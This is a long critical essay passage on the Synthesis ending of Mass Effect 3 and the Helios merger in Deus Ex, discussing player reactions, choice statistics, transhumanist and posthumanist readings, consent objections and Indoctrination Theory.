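In March 2012, players who chose Synthesis learned very little about what they had done. Every option showed a wave of coloured light, the relays breaking apart and the *Normandy* crash-landing on a jungle planet; for Synthesis, the light was green. In *Assuming Direct Control* (2012), published on a UT Austin blog, a sociologist called the differences between the choices inconsequential. A writer for The Escapist chose Synthesis to ensure a peaceful future for all life, but it left her feeling empty because she did not know whether Shepard's friends were alive.

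Some angry players made formal complaints. Uncanny Magazine's *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3's Ending Was Bad Actually* recalls that one fan complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Others alleged false advertising to the Better Business Bureau. PC Gamer quotes a petition with 13,000 signatures that demanded an ending in which players' earlier choices counted, and another that asked for a way to kill the Reapers without killing the geth. Ray Muzyka, BioWare's co-founder, called the feedback "incredibly painful" and said the studio had to accept it with humility. Some fans argued that the whole last scene was a Reaper deception, a reading known as Indoctrination Theory. John Perich, in the Overthinking It essay, was one of the few to defend the bleakness. He argued that the relays were a trap that drew civilisations towards the harvest, so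 leaving the relays standing would not have been a victory. Several of his readers replied that they had expected a sad ending and objected to how badly BioWare had told it.

BioWare released the Extended Cut three months later. The forum thread *BioWare Announces Mass Effect 3: Extended Cut* reproduces the announcement, which offered "further clarity" and more scenes but not a different outcome. In practice, the Extended Cut made every option less destructive. According to Fextralife's *Extended Cut* page, a relay's core breaks up but the rest stays intact, and later scenes show its repair, unless the player has a low score and has chosen Destroy or Control.

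The additions helped Synthesis most. Admiral Hackett now narrates the Destroy ending, Shepard narrates Control and EDI narrates Synthesis. In Synthesis, players who saved both the geth and the quarians also see them working side by side, with the quarians free of the sealed suits they had needed to survive. The merger now has visible benefits, described by a well-liked character whom Destroy would have killed. EDI is a persuasive narrator but not an impartial one, since she stood to gain more from Synthesis than almost anyone. The ending doesn't include the views of anyone who might have preferred to stay as they were.

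In the Extended Cut, the Catalyst also explains that it tried a similar solution in the past and always failed, because "the organics were not ready. It is not something that can be...forced." Then it tells Shepard, "You are ready. And you may choose it." These statements fit together badly, because the Catalyst never says what makes organic beings ready now, apart from remarking to a hesitant Shepard that synthetics are "already part of you". That is literally true of Shepard, whom scientists brought back from the dead with artificial parts at the start of the second game. As Crouse observes, the player had no say in that operation. Shepard's readiness is poor evidence that everyone else is ready, and critics who regard Synthesis as coercion emphasize that nobody else gets to choose.

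### What players chose

BioWare published figures on players' decisions in the *Legendary Edition* in November 2021. *Player Choices in Mass Effect* (Dygas, 2021) reports that 45% chose Destroy, 30% Synthesis, 17% Control and 8% Refusal. Destroy was the most common choice but not a majority, although Push Square wrote that most players had destroyed the Reapers.

The 30% figure probably understates how attractive Synthesis was to players who could choose it, because it includes players with fewer than 6,200 points, who could not. The published figures do not separate out these players, but if they were a quarter of the total, for example, then 40% of the rest chose Synthesis. Destroy benefits from being available to nearly everyone and from being the only ending in which Shepard might live. The figures also come from the remaster, which includes the Extended Cut, so they do not show how many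 players wanted Synthesis in the original release, when the ending showed little more than a green light.

The figures don't show why players chose as they did, either. One commenter at Push Square picked Synthesis in both versions of the game because anything else "would have felt wrong", and added that EDI was probably their favourite character. A player like that may have chosen Synthesis mainly to save a friend. Some of those who chose Destroy presumably had no objection to merging and wanted the Reapers dead after three games of fighting them. The 8% who refused must include people who were curious, and perhaps some who fired at the Catalyst in irritation.

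### The sequel that would have had to decide

A new *Mass Effect* game set in the same galaxy would have had to address which ending had happened. Synthesis is the hardest to build on, since everyone would be part machine. RPG Site took the first trailer as a hint of the Destroy ending, because it showed an older Liara with no visible synthetic features and no Reapers in the sky.

BioWare never confirmed this. In November 2025, ScreenHub's *EA and BioWare 'remain committed' to Mass Effect franchise* quoted the studio's Mike Gamble on how a planned television series would fit the canon and the new game, but he named no ending. That month, a columnist in GamesRadar+'s *N7 Day 2025 could be hinting* suspected the studio was pointing to one ending but could not tell which. The publisher, Electronic Arts, closed BioWare and cancelled the new game on 21 October 2026, Ortutay (2026) reported for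 the Associated Press in *Video game developer BioWare shuts down, next 'Mass Effect' canceled*. Engadget's *EA is shutting down BioWare and cutting around 400 jobs* (2026) adds that the game was at an early stage, with only a small team working on it.

In GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect Universe would "clean up" Mass Effect 3's endings*, Catherynne Valente, one of the writers, says that the team worked for a long time to account for all the endings without favouring one kind of player over another. She rejects the idea that BioWare could simply have declared Destroy the true ending, because some players, herself included, feel strongly about Synthesis. Multiplayer.it's *Mass Effect Universe avrebbe fatto luce sui finali di ME3* reports that the story would have taken place 600 years after the trilogy. Valente says the team combined several solutions, but a confidentiality agreement prevents her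 from saying what they were.

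## Do these endings argue for transhumanism?

A player can feel strongly about Synthesis, as Valente does, without wanting anything like it in real life. Transhumanists do want people to go beyond their biology, and some have hoped that video games would persuade others. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, asked them about this while studying the role of games in their movement.

### Geraci's study

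*Video Games and the Transhuman Inclination* (Geraci, 2012), published in *Zygon* in December 2012, nine months after *Mass Effect 3* came out, describes transhumanism as a religious system whose followers hope technology will free them from human limits, including death. Geraci studied how games had become part of transhumanist thought and practice, without trying to judge whether transhumanist predictions will come true. The research involved following web forums and e-mail lists, interviewing game designers, players and transhumanists, and sending a short survey to two transhumanist mailing lists, the Order of Cosmic Engineers and the Turing Church.

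Geraci argues that every game is implicitly transhumanist. Players gain powers they lack in ordinary life, return from the dead and keep improving. He thinks the improvement matters more than the powers, and compares it with "perpetual progress", the first principle of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group of the 1980s and 1990s. When he asked Sheldon Pacotti, the lead writer of both Ion Storm games, whether games were inherently transhumanist, Pacotti more or less agreed, but compared transhumanism to magic in a fantasy story and to "a double-jump in Mario". If a double jump counts as transhumanist, so does nearly everything a player does in any game, and the label doesn't distinguish merging with Helios from the rest of play.

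Geraci also claims, more narrowly, that some games lead players to think about transhumanism through their stories. *Deus Ex* is his main example. He says that players can choose their own paths, although the games seem "loaded" in favour of certain transhuman futures, which he does not specify.

Geraci sees transhumanism gradually becoming normal in *Mass Effect*. Governments in the first game restrict AI and most genetic engineering. Scientists then rebuild the dead Shepard with artificial parts, and by the third game the player depends on an AI companion and may grow fond of her. Geraci compares this change with the acceptance of in vitro fertilisation, which the bioethicist Leon Kass attacked in the 1970s and later accepted.

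The comparison fits the story until its last few minutes, but Geraci does not discuss Synthesis. Destroy was the most common choice in BioWare's figures, even though it kills the AI companion. Not everyone had unlocked Synthesis, so the figures don't refute Geraci, but getting used to machines evidently did not make most players want to merge with them.

Thirty-five people answered the survey. Geraci discarded the answers of two who said they were not transhumanists at all, which left 33 who called themselves "definitely" or "somewhat" transhumanist. About half thought that transhumanist ideas influence how people design and play games. 67% believed that games incline players to accept the basic transhumanist goal of overcoming human limits through technology, and 69% that games incline players towards a transhuman sense of self. Ninety per cent thought that games and virtual worlds could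 help to build transhumanist communities.

### How far the survey goes

Both results on influence may well represent 22 people. That is two-thirds of 33, and it rounds to 69% of 32 if one person skipped a question, whereas no whole number out of 33 rounds to 69%. Even with a random sample of this size, the true figure could lie anywhere between about half and four-fifths.

The sample also wasn't random. Geraci was looking for committed transhumanists interested in games, and he found them on two mailing lists that such people join. Players who found the Helios ending of *Deus Ex* repellent would have had little reason to join either list.

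The survey's main problem is that he asked people whether they believed games influence players, and a larger sample would not have solved this. People who care about a cause and love games have an obvious reason to think the games help it. To measure influence, a researcher would have to ask players for their views before and after playing, or compare them with similar people who had not played. The survey does show how much hope this group placed in games. Given who was answering, it is perhaps surprising that about a third did not agree.

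A few respondents had doubts about games in general. One thought most keen players want to escape reality. Another worried that a good game could be a "serious threat to transhumanist goals" because people absorbed in it would do nothing useful.

The forum posts that Geraci collected are more concrete. On the website named after Kurzweil, a player who had tried the first *Deus Ex* nine years earlier called it a great introduction to the transhumanist movement for young, mainstream people. A *Mass Effect* fan said their interest in transhumanist thought came from playing *Deus Ex* and the strategy game *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri* almost ten years before. A third person, replying to a discussion of transhumanism in *Deus Ex*, had never really heard of the subject and wanted to hear more.

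Geraci presents these remarks as signs that games can convert people to transhumanism. Only the *Mass Effect* fan clearly describes a change in their own interests, and that person credits two games. The third commenter was responding to a conversation about the game. It's reasonable to believe that *Deus Ex* introduced some people to transhumanism, since they say so and have no reason to lie. But people who played it and thought no more about the subject would not have posted in these threads. None of the remarks Geraci quotes mentions merging with Helios.

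Transhumanists seem to have admired the game for its range. Kyle Munkittrick, in Discover's *I Would Hope That Saner Minds Would Prevail*, wrote that among transhumanists it had raised every imaginable issue about humanity's fusion with technology. He called *Invisible War* a "crummy exploitation" of the original's success, although that sequel, unlike the original, offers the merger to everyone.

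Some transhumanists thought they would have to make a persuasive game themselves. In 2010, members of the Order of Cosmic Engineers discussed a game that would introduce mind uploading to "the hip young crowd", but saw little chance of finding the money. Alex Peake, a programmer and activist, went further with *Code Hero*, a game that teaches programming, and had one of its characters mention real transhumanist organisations. Both projects were meant to make transhumanist ideas familiar, so neither needed a merger ending like the one in *Deus Ex*. Mentioning an organisation in dialogue may serve that purpose equally well.

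### What the designers intended

Pacotti was an unlikely advocate for transhumanism. He told Geraci that when he wrote the script he knew the work of Kurzweil and of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had proposed moving human minds into computers. But he said he had always been a sceptic, and had noticed "how neatly their futurist timelines align with their own life expectancies".

Pacotti described the Helios ending as a choice for "the player who lusts for power", who becomes part of a god-like intelligence and imposes order on the planet. Alternatively, he said, the player could recoil from "the transhumanists", meaning the people who had created augmentations as a means of control. In this answer the transhumanists are the game's villains, which is hard to reconcile with any wish to recruit for them. However, Pacotti was speaking twelve years after the game came out, and he added that he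 had wanted to include many viewpoints and let players decide.

Tom Francis of PC Gamer chose Helios to give the machine a conscience, and the Rock Paper Shotgun critic chose it mainly out of objection to the other two endings. Players who explained this choice did not usually describe a lust for power, so Pacotti's description may fit the character better than the people who played him.

Pacotti told Vice that even while writing Helios's lines, he doubted that AI would resemble a human mind. He expected it to enter daily life slowly, making people more capable in mundane ways while "subtly robbing us of decision-making power". His example was a driver who says the GPS made them take a wrong turn. In the game, a machine with a personality asks Denton for his consent and Denton can think it over, whereas Pacotti expected people to give up small decisions one after another, without being asked,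 because they would rather not be bothered. He also thought that a self-motivated AI was probably further off than 2052. He said this before *Deus Ex: Mankind Divided* came out in 2016, and fewer people would say it so confidently now.

Warren Spector, who directed *Deus Ex*, disclaimed any message. In an interview for the game's 25th anniversary, reported in PC Gamer's *Deus Ex devs say they weren't trying to make a statement*, he said that anyone with a statement to make should make a film or write a book. He called his own view of the right future for humanity "irrelevant". Joshua Wolens, who wrote the article, doubts that designers can keep their views out of a game, because those views affect the world they depict and the choices they allow. He considers *Deus Ex* fairly liberal despite its radical factions.

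Wolens's objection applies well to the ending. Ion Storm decided which futures a player could choose, and Denton does not hand power to an elected government in any of them. A player who thinks the world of 2052 needs more democracy cannot act on that opinion, except perhaps by blowing up the network and hoping that Tong's city-states turn out to be democratic. The choice about technology is more balanced, since a player can destroy the network, leave it in human hands or merge with the AI.

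Offering several endings also makes it harder for any one of them to work as an argument. A storyline normally makes its stopping point seem natural and necessary, and McKenzie Wark argues in *Gamer Theory* that a game with four endings exposes a little more of how this is done. (The number fits *Invisible War*, since the first game has three.) A player who has watched Denton join Helios, then reloaded and watched him destroy it, knows that the designers could make either future look like the conclusion of the same story.

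BioWare's intentions are harder to establish. Nardi (2025), reviewing Jerome Winter's 2023 book on the trilogy in *Review of Bioware's Mass Effect*, points out that no single person controlled the whole story and that the lead writer left midway through the series. But the studio was more willing than Spector to take responsibility for the result. According to Blomquist's doctoral thesis on the series, *In Transmedia Res* (2023), the game's director, Casey Hudson, refused to replace the endings because a different one would be "not our story". BioWare was defending its right to write the ending, but that doesn't mean it was recommending Synthesis.

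The colours of the endings do not settle the question either. Throughout the trilogy, blue marks the merciful "paragon" choices and red the ruthless "renegade" ones. As Blomquist observes, Control is blue, Destroy is red and Synthesis is a neutral green. If players had taken these colours as moral advice, most would have chosen Control. Winter cites BioWare data in which 92% of players chose paragon options, yet only 17% chose Control in the *Legendary Edition*. The two figures may describe different groups of players, but the gap is so wide that colour can hardly have decided the choice of ending for many of them.

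Players can also reject a designer's view even when it is clear. Jason Rohrer, who told Geraci that transhumanism was "the same old snake oil", made a small game called *Immortality* (2007) to challenge people who want to live forever. The player can choose to live forever and stack blocks until boredom makes death attractive. Geraci counted 38 comments on The Escapist's website that took a position on immortality, and 28 favoured it. One commenter thought the game itself supported living forever. These players probably already held their opinions, and the game did not change them.

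### Helios as the Singularity

The fan reading of the Helios ending as Kurzweil's Singularity therefore does not depend on Pacotti having believed in it. Ruined Chapel grants that it might seem unfair to make the player choose between an all-powerful machine-god and another Dark Age. The blogger defends the ending as dramatising the idea that certain technologies, once created, lead inexorably down a certain path.

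A choice is an odd way to dramatise this, because the player can leave the path by destroying the base. The reading also omits Everett, who would keep Helios as a tool, as does Pacotti's answer to Geraci, which contrasts only the merger and the dark age. With only those two options, Helios represents technology and Tong represents giving it up, so anyone who dislikes dark ages ends up on the side of the Singularity. With all three, a player can favour technology and still refuse to merge, but has to accept the Illuminati, which is a serious drawback, though a political one.

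The blogger Ruined Chapel praises *Deus Ex* but thinks it could explore transhumanism more fully, because so much of its story is about a worldwide conspiracy that has nothing to do with transhumanism or AI. In the blogger's opinion, *Human Revolution*, which has no merger ending, handles the theme better because it deals with what augmentation does to one man's mind and how strangers in the street react to him.

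Davtyan summarises an article by Sandy Appleöff Lyons and Lisa Brown Jaloza that treats Denton as an allegory of Jesus Christ and the augmentations as the key to salvation. A saviour who is both human and divine fits the Helios ending quite well, as does Geraci's account of transhumanism as a religion. As with the Singularity, though, the first game reserves the transformation for one man.

Davtyan adds that the developers deliberately placed transhumanism in a religious framework. The title, the password "icarus" and the closing quotation from Voltaire are certainly deliberate, but religious imagery can express doubt about a project as easily as approval, and a comparison to Icarus is usually critical.

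### What a persuasive ending would have to show

*Deus per Machinam?* (Foith, 2013), a master's thesis from Vienna about *Human Revolution*, suggests a more exact way to judge whether a game makes a case for a technology. It uses the idea of a diegetic prototype, an invention that exists and works inside a story, to examine how the game shows players that its augmentations are needed, benevolent and viable. Foith assumes, without testing it, that games influence how audiences see technology. *Future Imperfect*, a thesis from Utrecht on the two prequels, argues that cyberpunk stories, usually set in bleak high-tech futures, bring scepticism about augmentation into people's ideas of the future. A technology that works inside a story is therefore not automatically attractive.

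Foith's criteria are still useful for the mergers. The first *Deus Ex* makes a strong case that somebody must replace Page, and a weaker one that it has to be an AI. It doesn't settle whether the merged ruler will be benevolent, and the sequel reveals that the merger went wrong. *Invisible War* comes closer to advocacy, because its ApostleCorp ending shows a merged humanity doing well. That ending would be the best one for a transhumanist to use to persuade people, except that the game was unpopular with players.

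The argument for Synthesis is most convincing about its benefits, at least in the Extended Cut, where EDI describes a galaxy at peace. The claim that it is needed depends on the Catalyst's doubtful theory that war is inevitable, and only a few lines of dialogue support the idea that it could work.

The novelist Max Gladstone goes through those lines in *Crisis on Question Mountain*. The Catalyst promises everyone a new DNA, but DNA is a particular molecule, which machines do not have and many of the aliens don't share with humans. Shepard's "energy" is supposed to power a change across the whole galaxy, but converting an entire human body into energy would not provide nearly enough. Players who accept Synthesis therefore have to accept it as something close to a miracle. By comparison, *Human Revolution* had a science consultant, Will Rosellini, who helped with its augmentations.

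### Critics who welcomed Synthesis

Gladstone nevertheless admires the ending. He calls the other two options untenable and Synthesis "the Better Way". He thinks the trilogy is about cycles and the choices that end them, so it should finish with a choice that ends the largest cycle. He blames players' anger in 2012 on the dialogue, which raised so many practical questions that they could not think about anything else. He would even leave the scientific explanation of Synthesis as it is, provided the rest of the scene made sense, because the event ought to feel "mystical and redemptive".

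He also cites Film Crit Hulk, a pseudonymous critic who compared the trilogy with *Citizen Kane*. Hulk defended even the near-identical closing scenes, the feature that players mocked most. He thought that players were supposed to stand on the unknown planet with EDI and Joker, the *Normandy*'s pilot, and wonder what sort of world they had made.

Neither critic argues that people should merge with machines. Gladstone likes Synthesis as the resolution of a story about sacrifice and rebirth, just as one could like the end of a religious epic without sharing its faith. Other defenders did not need to prefer Synthesis. A writer in Uncanny Magazine, who at first saw the ending as flawed but misunderstood art and later changed their mind, credits Kenneth Shepard of Fanbyte with perhaps the best argument for it, that it denies players a solution without drawbacks. That argument applies equally to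 all the options. Other readings are hostile, such as the claim in Input's *Mass Effect 3 works better as propaganda than RPG* that Synthesis is morally identical to what the Reapers do.

The protests had little to do with transhumanism either. Blomquist writes that fans sent BioWare cupcakes with red, blue and green icing, all vanilla because the senders thought the endings differed only in colour. These players could hardly have taken Synthesis as an argument for transhumanism, since they saw no meaningful difference between it and Destroy.

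### The posthumanist reading

*Posthuman = Postgender?* (Spahn 2014), an article in the German game studies journal *Paidia*, makes the strongest claim that Synthesis expresses a philosophy, but the philosophy is posthumanism: it calls the ending "a radically posthumanist alternative". Julia Spahn takes from the literary scholar Myra Seaman a distinction between the "popular culture posthuman", also called transhumanism, and theoretical posthumanism. The first treats mind and body as separate, with the hope that science will perfect the weak body while some essential humanity stays safe inside it. Theoretical posthumanism denies that there is any such essence and aims to undo pairs such as human and non-human or male and female, in which one side is defined by contrast with a supposedly lesser one.

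In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles traces how scientists and novelists came to think of information as something that could exist apart from any material, with Moravec's proposal to move the mind into a computer as a main example. To imagine a mind leaving its body, one must already think of a person as a mind that owns a body. Uploading keeps this traditional picture of the self and merely gives the self a better container. Hayles argues that human thinking depends on having a human body, so a mind without one would not be the same mind. She does not object to joining people with machines, and she points out that people already think with the help of their tools, but she rejects the dream of escaping the body and living forever.

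By this standard, Control is the transhumanist ending of *Mass Effect 3*, because Shepard's body dies while the thoughts and memories survive and command a fleet. Helios makes a similar assumption when it tells Denton that people are their choices, since that leaves out the body. Synthesis differs because it changes everyone's bodies, so that nobody remains purely human or purely machine.

Spahn finds both kinds of thinking in the trilogy. Cerberus rebuilds Shepard's body after two years of death, and Shepard's character is unchanged, as if the mind had been stored elsewhere. At this point in *Mass Effect 2*, players can completely redesign Shepard's face but cannot change Shepard's sex. Spahn concludes that the games need one unquestioned category because so much else in them threatens to dissolve the human. Most of the friendly aliens also come in two familiar sexes, and EDI has an exaggeratedly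 female body and a human boyfriend.

Spahn values Synthesis because it dissolves the opposition between self and other, with results for each individual that nobody can foresee. Control and Destroy, she says, restore the old order and its power relations. But she is disappointed by how Synthesis looks on screen. People get a new eye colour and lines like circuits on their skin, but the character models stay the same, so men and women otherwise look as they did before. She still finds it significant that Joker and EDI face the future together on their new planet, "a posthuman Adam and Eve". The comparison also shows how little has changed, since a man and a woman starting the world again is a very traditional image.

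Spahn's description of the closing scenes fits the original release. In the Extended Cut, the quarians are also freed from their sealed suits. This makes the ending happier but moves it closer to transhumanism, because transhumanists hope for technology that cures a species of its bodily weakness.

The Catalyst's own explanation also counts against Spahn. It presents the merger as an improvement, saying that organic beings "will be perfected" by integrating with technology. It also says that the Crucible will break down and disperse "the essence of who and what you are". Gladstone asks whether this means that Shepard has a soul, in a series that had until then explained even mind control by electromagnetism. Someone who agreed with Hayles could welcome the merged galaxy but would have to reject this account of how it came about.

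A posthumanist would also question the problem that Synthesis is supposed to solve, because it depends on the Catalyst's division of life into organic and synthetic. Gladstone is not making a posthumanist argument, but he notes that Shepard is already partly artificial, that every human with the telekinetic powers called biotics has implants, and that the machines that spend time with organic beings come to understand them very well. If the two sides were already mixing on their own, there was no need for someone to mix them all at once.

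*Deus Ex* has less of this trouble. In a posthumanist article that Davtyan summarises, Ahmadian Attari and Atashi emphasise that the game's humans are in conflict with one another, not with aliens or androids. Helios offers to solve a problem of human government, so a player can accept its offer without believing that people and machines are natural enemies.

Blomquist, whose thesis is the most recent substantial study of *Mass Effect* among these works, uses posthumanist ideas but applies them to the player. Drawing on the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, he argues that the player and Shepard form a hybrid in which neither can do without the other. He rejects the view that Shepard is either a tool in the player's hands or a separate character. He also disagrees with scholars who describe players as gods. He argues that agency in a game means acting and responding in ways that matter within limits,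 and that players should stop expecting complete control.

The Synthesis ending of *Mass Effect 3* conflicts with Geraci's idea that games are transhumanist because they empower people. The player spends dozens of hours making Shepard stronger and then has to give Shepard up to reach it. Blomquist describes both Control and Synthesis as sacrificing Shepard's human identity to merge with the Reapers, and he values endings that let players feel a loss they cannot prevent. That is a good reason to admire the scene, but a transhumanist would presumably want the person who accepts the merger to survive and benefit from it.

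## Why do some players and critics read merger as coercion or a trap?

Commander Shepard agrees to the sacrifice that Synthesis requires, but nobody else in the galaxy knows about the proposal, so some critics see the ending as an assault on billions of people. Many fans concluded that the Catalyst was deceiving Shepard. The objections about consent and deception are independent, so either would stand even if the other failed.

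### One person decides for everyone

In Uncanny Magazine, the critic Katherine Cross objects to Synthesis on grounds of consent. It turns everybody into a kind of cyborg, which she would "find cool, personally", but she imagines that billions of people would have profound personal, moral and spiritual objections. Her argument is stronger because she likes the idea herself, which makes it hard to attribute her objection to a fear of technology.

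Shepard can raise the same objection in the game. Mass Effect Indoctrination (2012), a fan site, reprints the conversation from the Extended Cut. If the player picks the line "That's a big change", Shepard says, "You're asking me to change everything, everyone. I can't make that decision." The Catalyst asks why not and points to Shepard's implants. Shepard calls that beside the point, and the Catalyst replies that time is up. The player can still choose Synthesis. Cross's complaint that the game never challenges the decision or shows any moral struggle over it is a little unfair to this version, but the Catalyst never answers the objection.

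Chris Hepler, the BioWare writer responsible for EDI, does not share her enthusiasm for Synthesis in the epilogue she narrates. He told TheGamer that Synthesis "basically violates the entire galaxy's bodily autonomy without consent". He thought this was good for the story because it meant that none of the three options was the right answer for everyone.

An essayist in Input claims, more harshly, that Synthesis is "morally identical" to what the Reapers do, since both reduce many races to one. The Catalyst expects peace once all life shares the same DNA, so it must believe that biological difference causes conflict. The essayist calls this belief social Darwinism and compares Shepard with Winston Smith in George Orwell's *1984*, who comes to accept the politics of the power he fought.

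"Identical" is too strong. The Reapers kill people and process their bodies, whereas people survive Synthesis, and in the Extended Cut the quarians are still recognisably quarians. But the Reapers and a Shepard who picks Synthesis both believe that someone powerful may remake everyone else, without permission, to prevent a future war. The essay also explains the Catalyst's beliefs better than the outlook of the game as a whole. It recommends playing without decisions carried over from the earlier games, in which case either the quarians or the geth must die. By the essay's own account, at least 80% of players of the 2021 remaster carried over decisions that let them make peace.

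### Do the replies work?

Defenders of Synthesis can point out that Shepard cannot avoid imposing a decision on others. Destroy kills EDI and the geth, who haven't consented either. Control gives one unelected mind command of the most powerful fleet in the galaxy. Refusing all the options lets the harvest continue, so a Shepard who refuses on principle also makes a fatal decision for everyone.

This reply works against anyone who prefers Destroy to Synthesis purely on grounds of consent, because the geth would presumably rather be altered than dead. But it doesn't show that Synthesis is the best option. Even if Shepard must impose something, it matters how much, and Control changes nobody's body except Shepard's. A player may still distrust Control because of the power it gives Shepard, but that objection isn't about consent.

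Another defence appeals to necessity. Open Letters Monthly's *Choices at the Event Horizon* grants that "at any cost" looks like the easiest answer when failure means extinction. It counters with a remark by Kaidan Alenko, one of Shepard's crew, that "sometimes the way a thing goes down does matter", because people have to live with themselves afterwards. John Perich of Overthinking It is more sympathetic to drastic action. He imagines someone who has a completely reliable vision that overpopulation will wipe out humanity in a thousand years unless the population falls by a billion within the next century, and who has a button that will kill a billion people. Perich doubts that any ordinary moral code could guide them.

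His example assumes that the vision is certain. Shepard can be certain that the Reapers are killing everyone, because Shepard can see them doing it, and this may well justify extreme measures to stop them. But all three uses of the weapon stop the harvest. To justify changing everyone's body as well, Shepard needs the additional claim that organic beings and machines will always fight, which rests largely on the Catalyst's word.

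The Catalyst even undermines its own case by telling Shepard that, now that Synthesis is possible, "it is inevitable we will reach synthesis". If that is true, people could get there gradually and by choice. Wars might kill many of them in the meantime, as a defender could argue, but a person could use the same argument to avoid asking permission for almost anything.

In Uncanny Magazine, Cross also answers the critic Kenneth Shepard's argument that the ending is right to deny players a clean solution. She replies that the series is about achieving ideal outcomes, such as stopping wars and saving whole civilisations. In her view, the ending makes the fantasy of power that games offer worse, rather than criticising it, by letting one person wipe out or transform entire species.

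Kenneth Shepard makes a reasonable case about the story, and Hepler's comments suggest that at least one of the writers saw it the same way. But this defence does not justify Synthesis as an act. An ending without a clean solution needs every option to be seriously wrong in some way, and Synthesis is wrong because it lacks consent.

The writers could also have avoided redesigning the survivors. Hepler wanted the Crucible to use the strong nuclear force, an idea he took from a novel by Nancy Kress. Its pulse would have destroyed anything containing heavy metals, such as the Reapers, but passed harmlessly through flesh, which is made of lighter atoms. Shepard, who has metal implants, would have died, and crews aboard ships might have died too. According to TheGamer, the project's leaders had approved Destroy, Control and Synthesis by the time Hepler worked this out, and he never pitched it.

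Synthesis changes the people whose approval is supposed to justify it. If it altered their wishes along with their bodies, their apparent happiness afterwards would be weak evidence that they approve of it. Players of *Mass Effect* have particular reason to worry about this, because the Reapers usually control people in a way that leaves them convinced that they agree.

### The theory that Shepard is losing control

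In the *Mass Effect* series, people who spend time near Reapers or their devices gradually come to think as the Reapers want, and usually mistake the new ideas for their own. This is called indoctrination, and Indoctrination Theory holds that it is happening to Shepard at the end of *Mass Effect 3*.

Fans assembled the theory on BioWare's own forum, where the main thread passed 815 pages within weeks of the game's release in March 2012, according to Game Rant's *'Mass Effect 3' Endings Explained*. Fans noted that Shepard had been exposed to Sovereign, the Reaper in the first game; to a half-built Reaper in the second; and to an alien artifact in the add-on *Arrival*. In some versions, Harbinger, the oldest Reaper, hits Shepard with a beam during the final charge in London, and everything afterwards happens in Shepard's head, so Shepard never reaches the Citadel. Other versions treat only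 the events after the final choice as a hallucination.

Believers in the theory start with a boy Shepard sees as the Reapers attack Earth at the beginning of the game. He runs into a building and later climbs alone into a shuttle, and nobody helps him or seems to notice him. He looks at Shepard, and then a Reaper destroys the shuttle. AmbiGaming Corner (2017) describes one version of the theory in which the boy may have been real at first, but only Shepard sees him after he enters the building. He comes to stand for everyone Shepard has failed to save. He reappears in Shepard's nightmares throughout the game, and the theory holds that the Reapers use him to add to Shepard's distress because emotional stress makes a person less able to resist them.

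A simpler explanation is that the soldiers are busy evacuating a city under attack, and the writers may have wanted a sad image. Shamus Young, in *Mass Effect Retrospective 48* (2016), finds nothing to interpret in the dreams, which he describes as a chase after a nameless boy through a generic spooky forest, in which "nothing is foreshadowed, and no information is conveyed".

The Catalyst's appearance is harder to dismiss, because it takes the form of this same boy. As the site Mass Effect Indoctrination argues, it could have got the image only from Shepard's mind, and it presumably chose a dead child to win sympathy. In *Leviathan*, which BioWare released after the Extended Cut, a creature similarly pulls Shepard into a hallucination, appears as people Shepard remembers and explains, "Your memories give voice to our words." The site treats the resemblance as proof that at least part of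 the Catalyst scene is a hallucination too. *Leviathan* shows that a mind in this setting can read Shepard's memories and use them to manipulate Shepard. But the add-on came later, so it can't show what BioWare meant in March 2012, and reading someone's memories falls short of controlling their decisions.

The scenes before the Catalyst appears are also dreamlike. Shepard walks along a single straight path on the Citadel, yet David Anderson, an old mentor who supposedly entered after Shepard, is already ahead. Then the Illusive Man suddenly appears. He argues for controlling the Reapers and Anderson for destroying them, and some players interpret the two men as two sides of Shepard's own mind. A dream would explain these oddities, but so would hurried writing, since the team was still working on the ending's dialogue in November 2011, four months before release.

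The theory gives each option a new meaning. Shepard has just told the Illusive Man that he cannot control the Reapers because they control him, so a Shepard who chooses Control a few minutes later has accepted the same delusion. Synthesis would let Reaper code into every living thing, just as the code had earlier entered the geth. Only a Shepard who chooses Destroy resists. The colours also fit the theory, since the paragon blue of Control and the renegade red of Destroy could be there to mislead players.

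Many fans found the decisive clue in the brief final shot that hints at Shepard's survival, which appears only after Destroy. A body lies in rubble and, as Den of Geek puts it, "a single breath is heard". Taken literally, Shepard's survival is strange, because Shepard was standing on an exploding space station and the Catalyst had warned that the blast would target synthetic technology, including the technology in Shepard's body. If Shepard has been lying in London all along, the breath is the moment of waking up.

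The shot could also be a reward for collecting the most war assets, which would explain why it depends on a score. The theory also leaves the trilogy without an ending, because if Shepard wakes in London, the Reapers are still attacking. The Extended Cut made this problem worse by adding long epilogues about rebuilding the galaxy. Believers must treat these as part of the hallucination too, including Admiral Hackett's narration after Destroy, when Shepard is supposed to have broken free.

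One forum member, LookingGlassMind, applied the indoctrination theory to the player as well. In a post that Game Rant reproduces, LookingGlassMind describes players agonising over ridiculous options, wondering why they can't argue with the Catalyst, and slowly beginning to accept that these are the only ways forward. "This is your indoctrination moment," LookingGlassMind writes. The post is doubtful as an account of what BioWare planned, but it describes rather well how many people came to choose an ending they disliked.

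### The mergers that go wrong

The theory was more persuasive because the series had taught players to distrust this kind of offer. Saren, the villain of the first game (2007), is an agent of the galactic government who has fallen under Sovereign's influence. By the end, his body is full of Reaper implants. Saren describes himself to Shepard as the future of organic life, a union of flesh and machine with the strengths of both and the weaknesses of neither. Shepard either fights him or persuades him that he is no longer in control of himself, which leads Saren to shoot himself.

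In *Mass Effect 3*, the Catalyst's promise that technology will perfect organic beings sounds much like Saren's speech in the first game, five years earlier. The Catalyst also controls the Reapers, one of which indoctrinated Saren. Players who remember him therefore have a good reason to be suspicious that doesn't depend on Shepard's dreams or the colours of the endings. In *Deus Ex*, the villain Bob Page also wants to merge, but Helios rejects him, whereas in *Mass Effect 3* the offer comes from the villain's side.

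Most of the other examples are worse. *Posthuman = Postgender?* describes the husks, captives whom Reaper technology has turned, alive or dead, into mindless soldiers. At the end of the second game, Shepard fights a giant Reaper shaped like a human skeleton, which the Reapers' servants have been feeding with the liquefied bodies of many people.

People also force merger on one another. In *Overlord*, an add-on to *Mass Effect 2*, a Cerberus scientist connects the brain of his brother, a mathematical genius, to a computer network in the hope of commanding the geth. This creates a hybrid that nobody can control. The distorted noise the player hears throughout turns out to be the brother begging for it to stop. The story combines the objection about consent with the fear of machines. Many people would have welcomed the scientist's goal in wartime, but he pursued it by using someone who could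 not get out.

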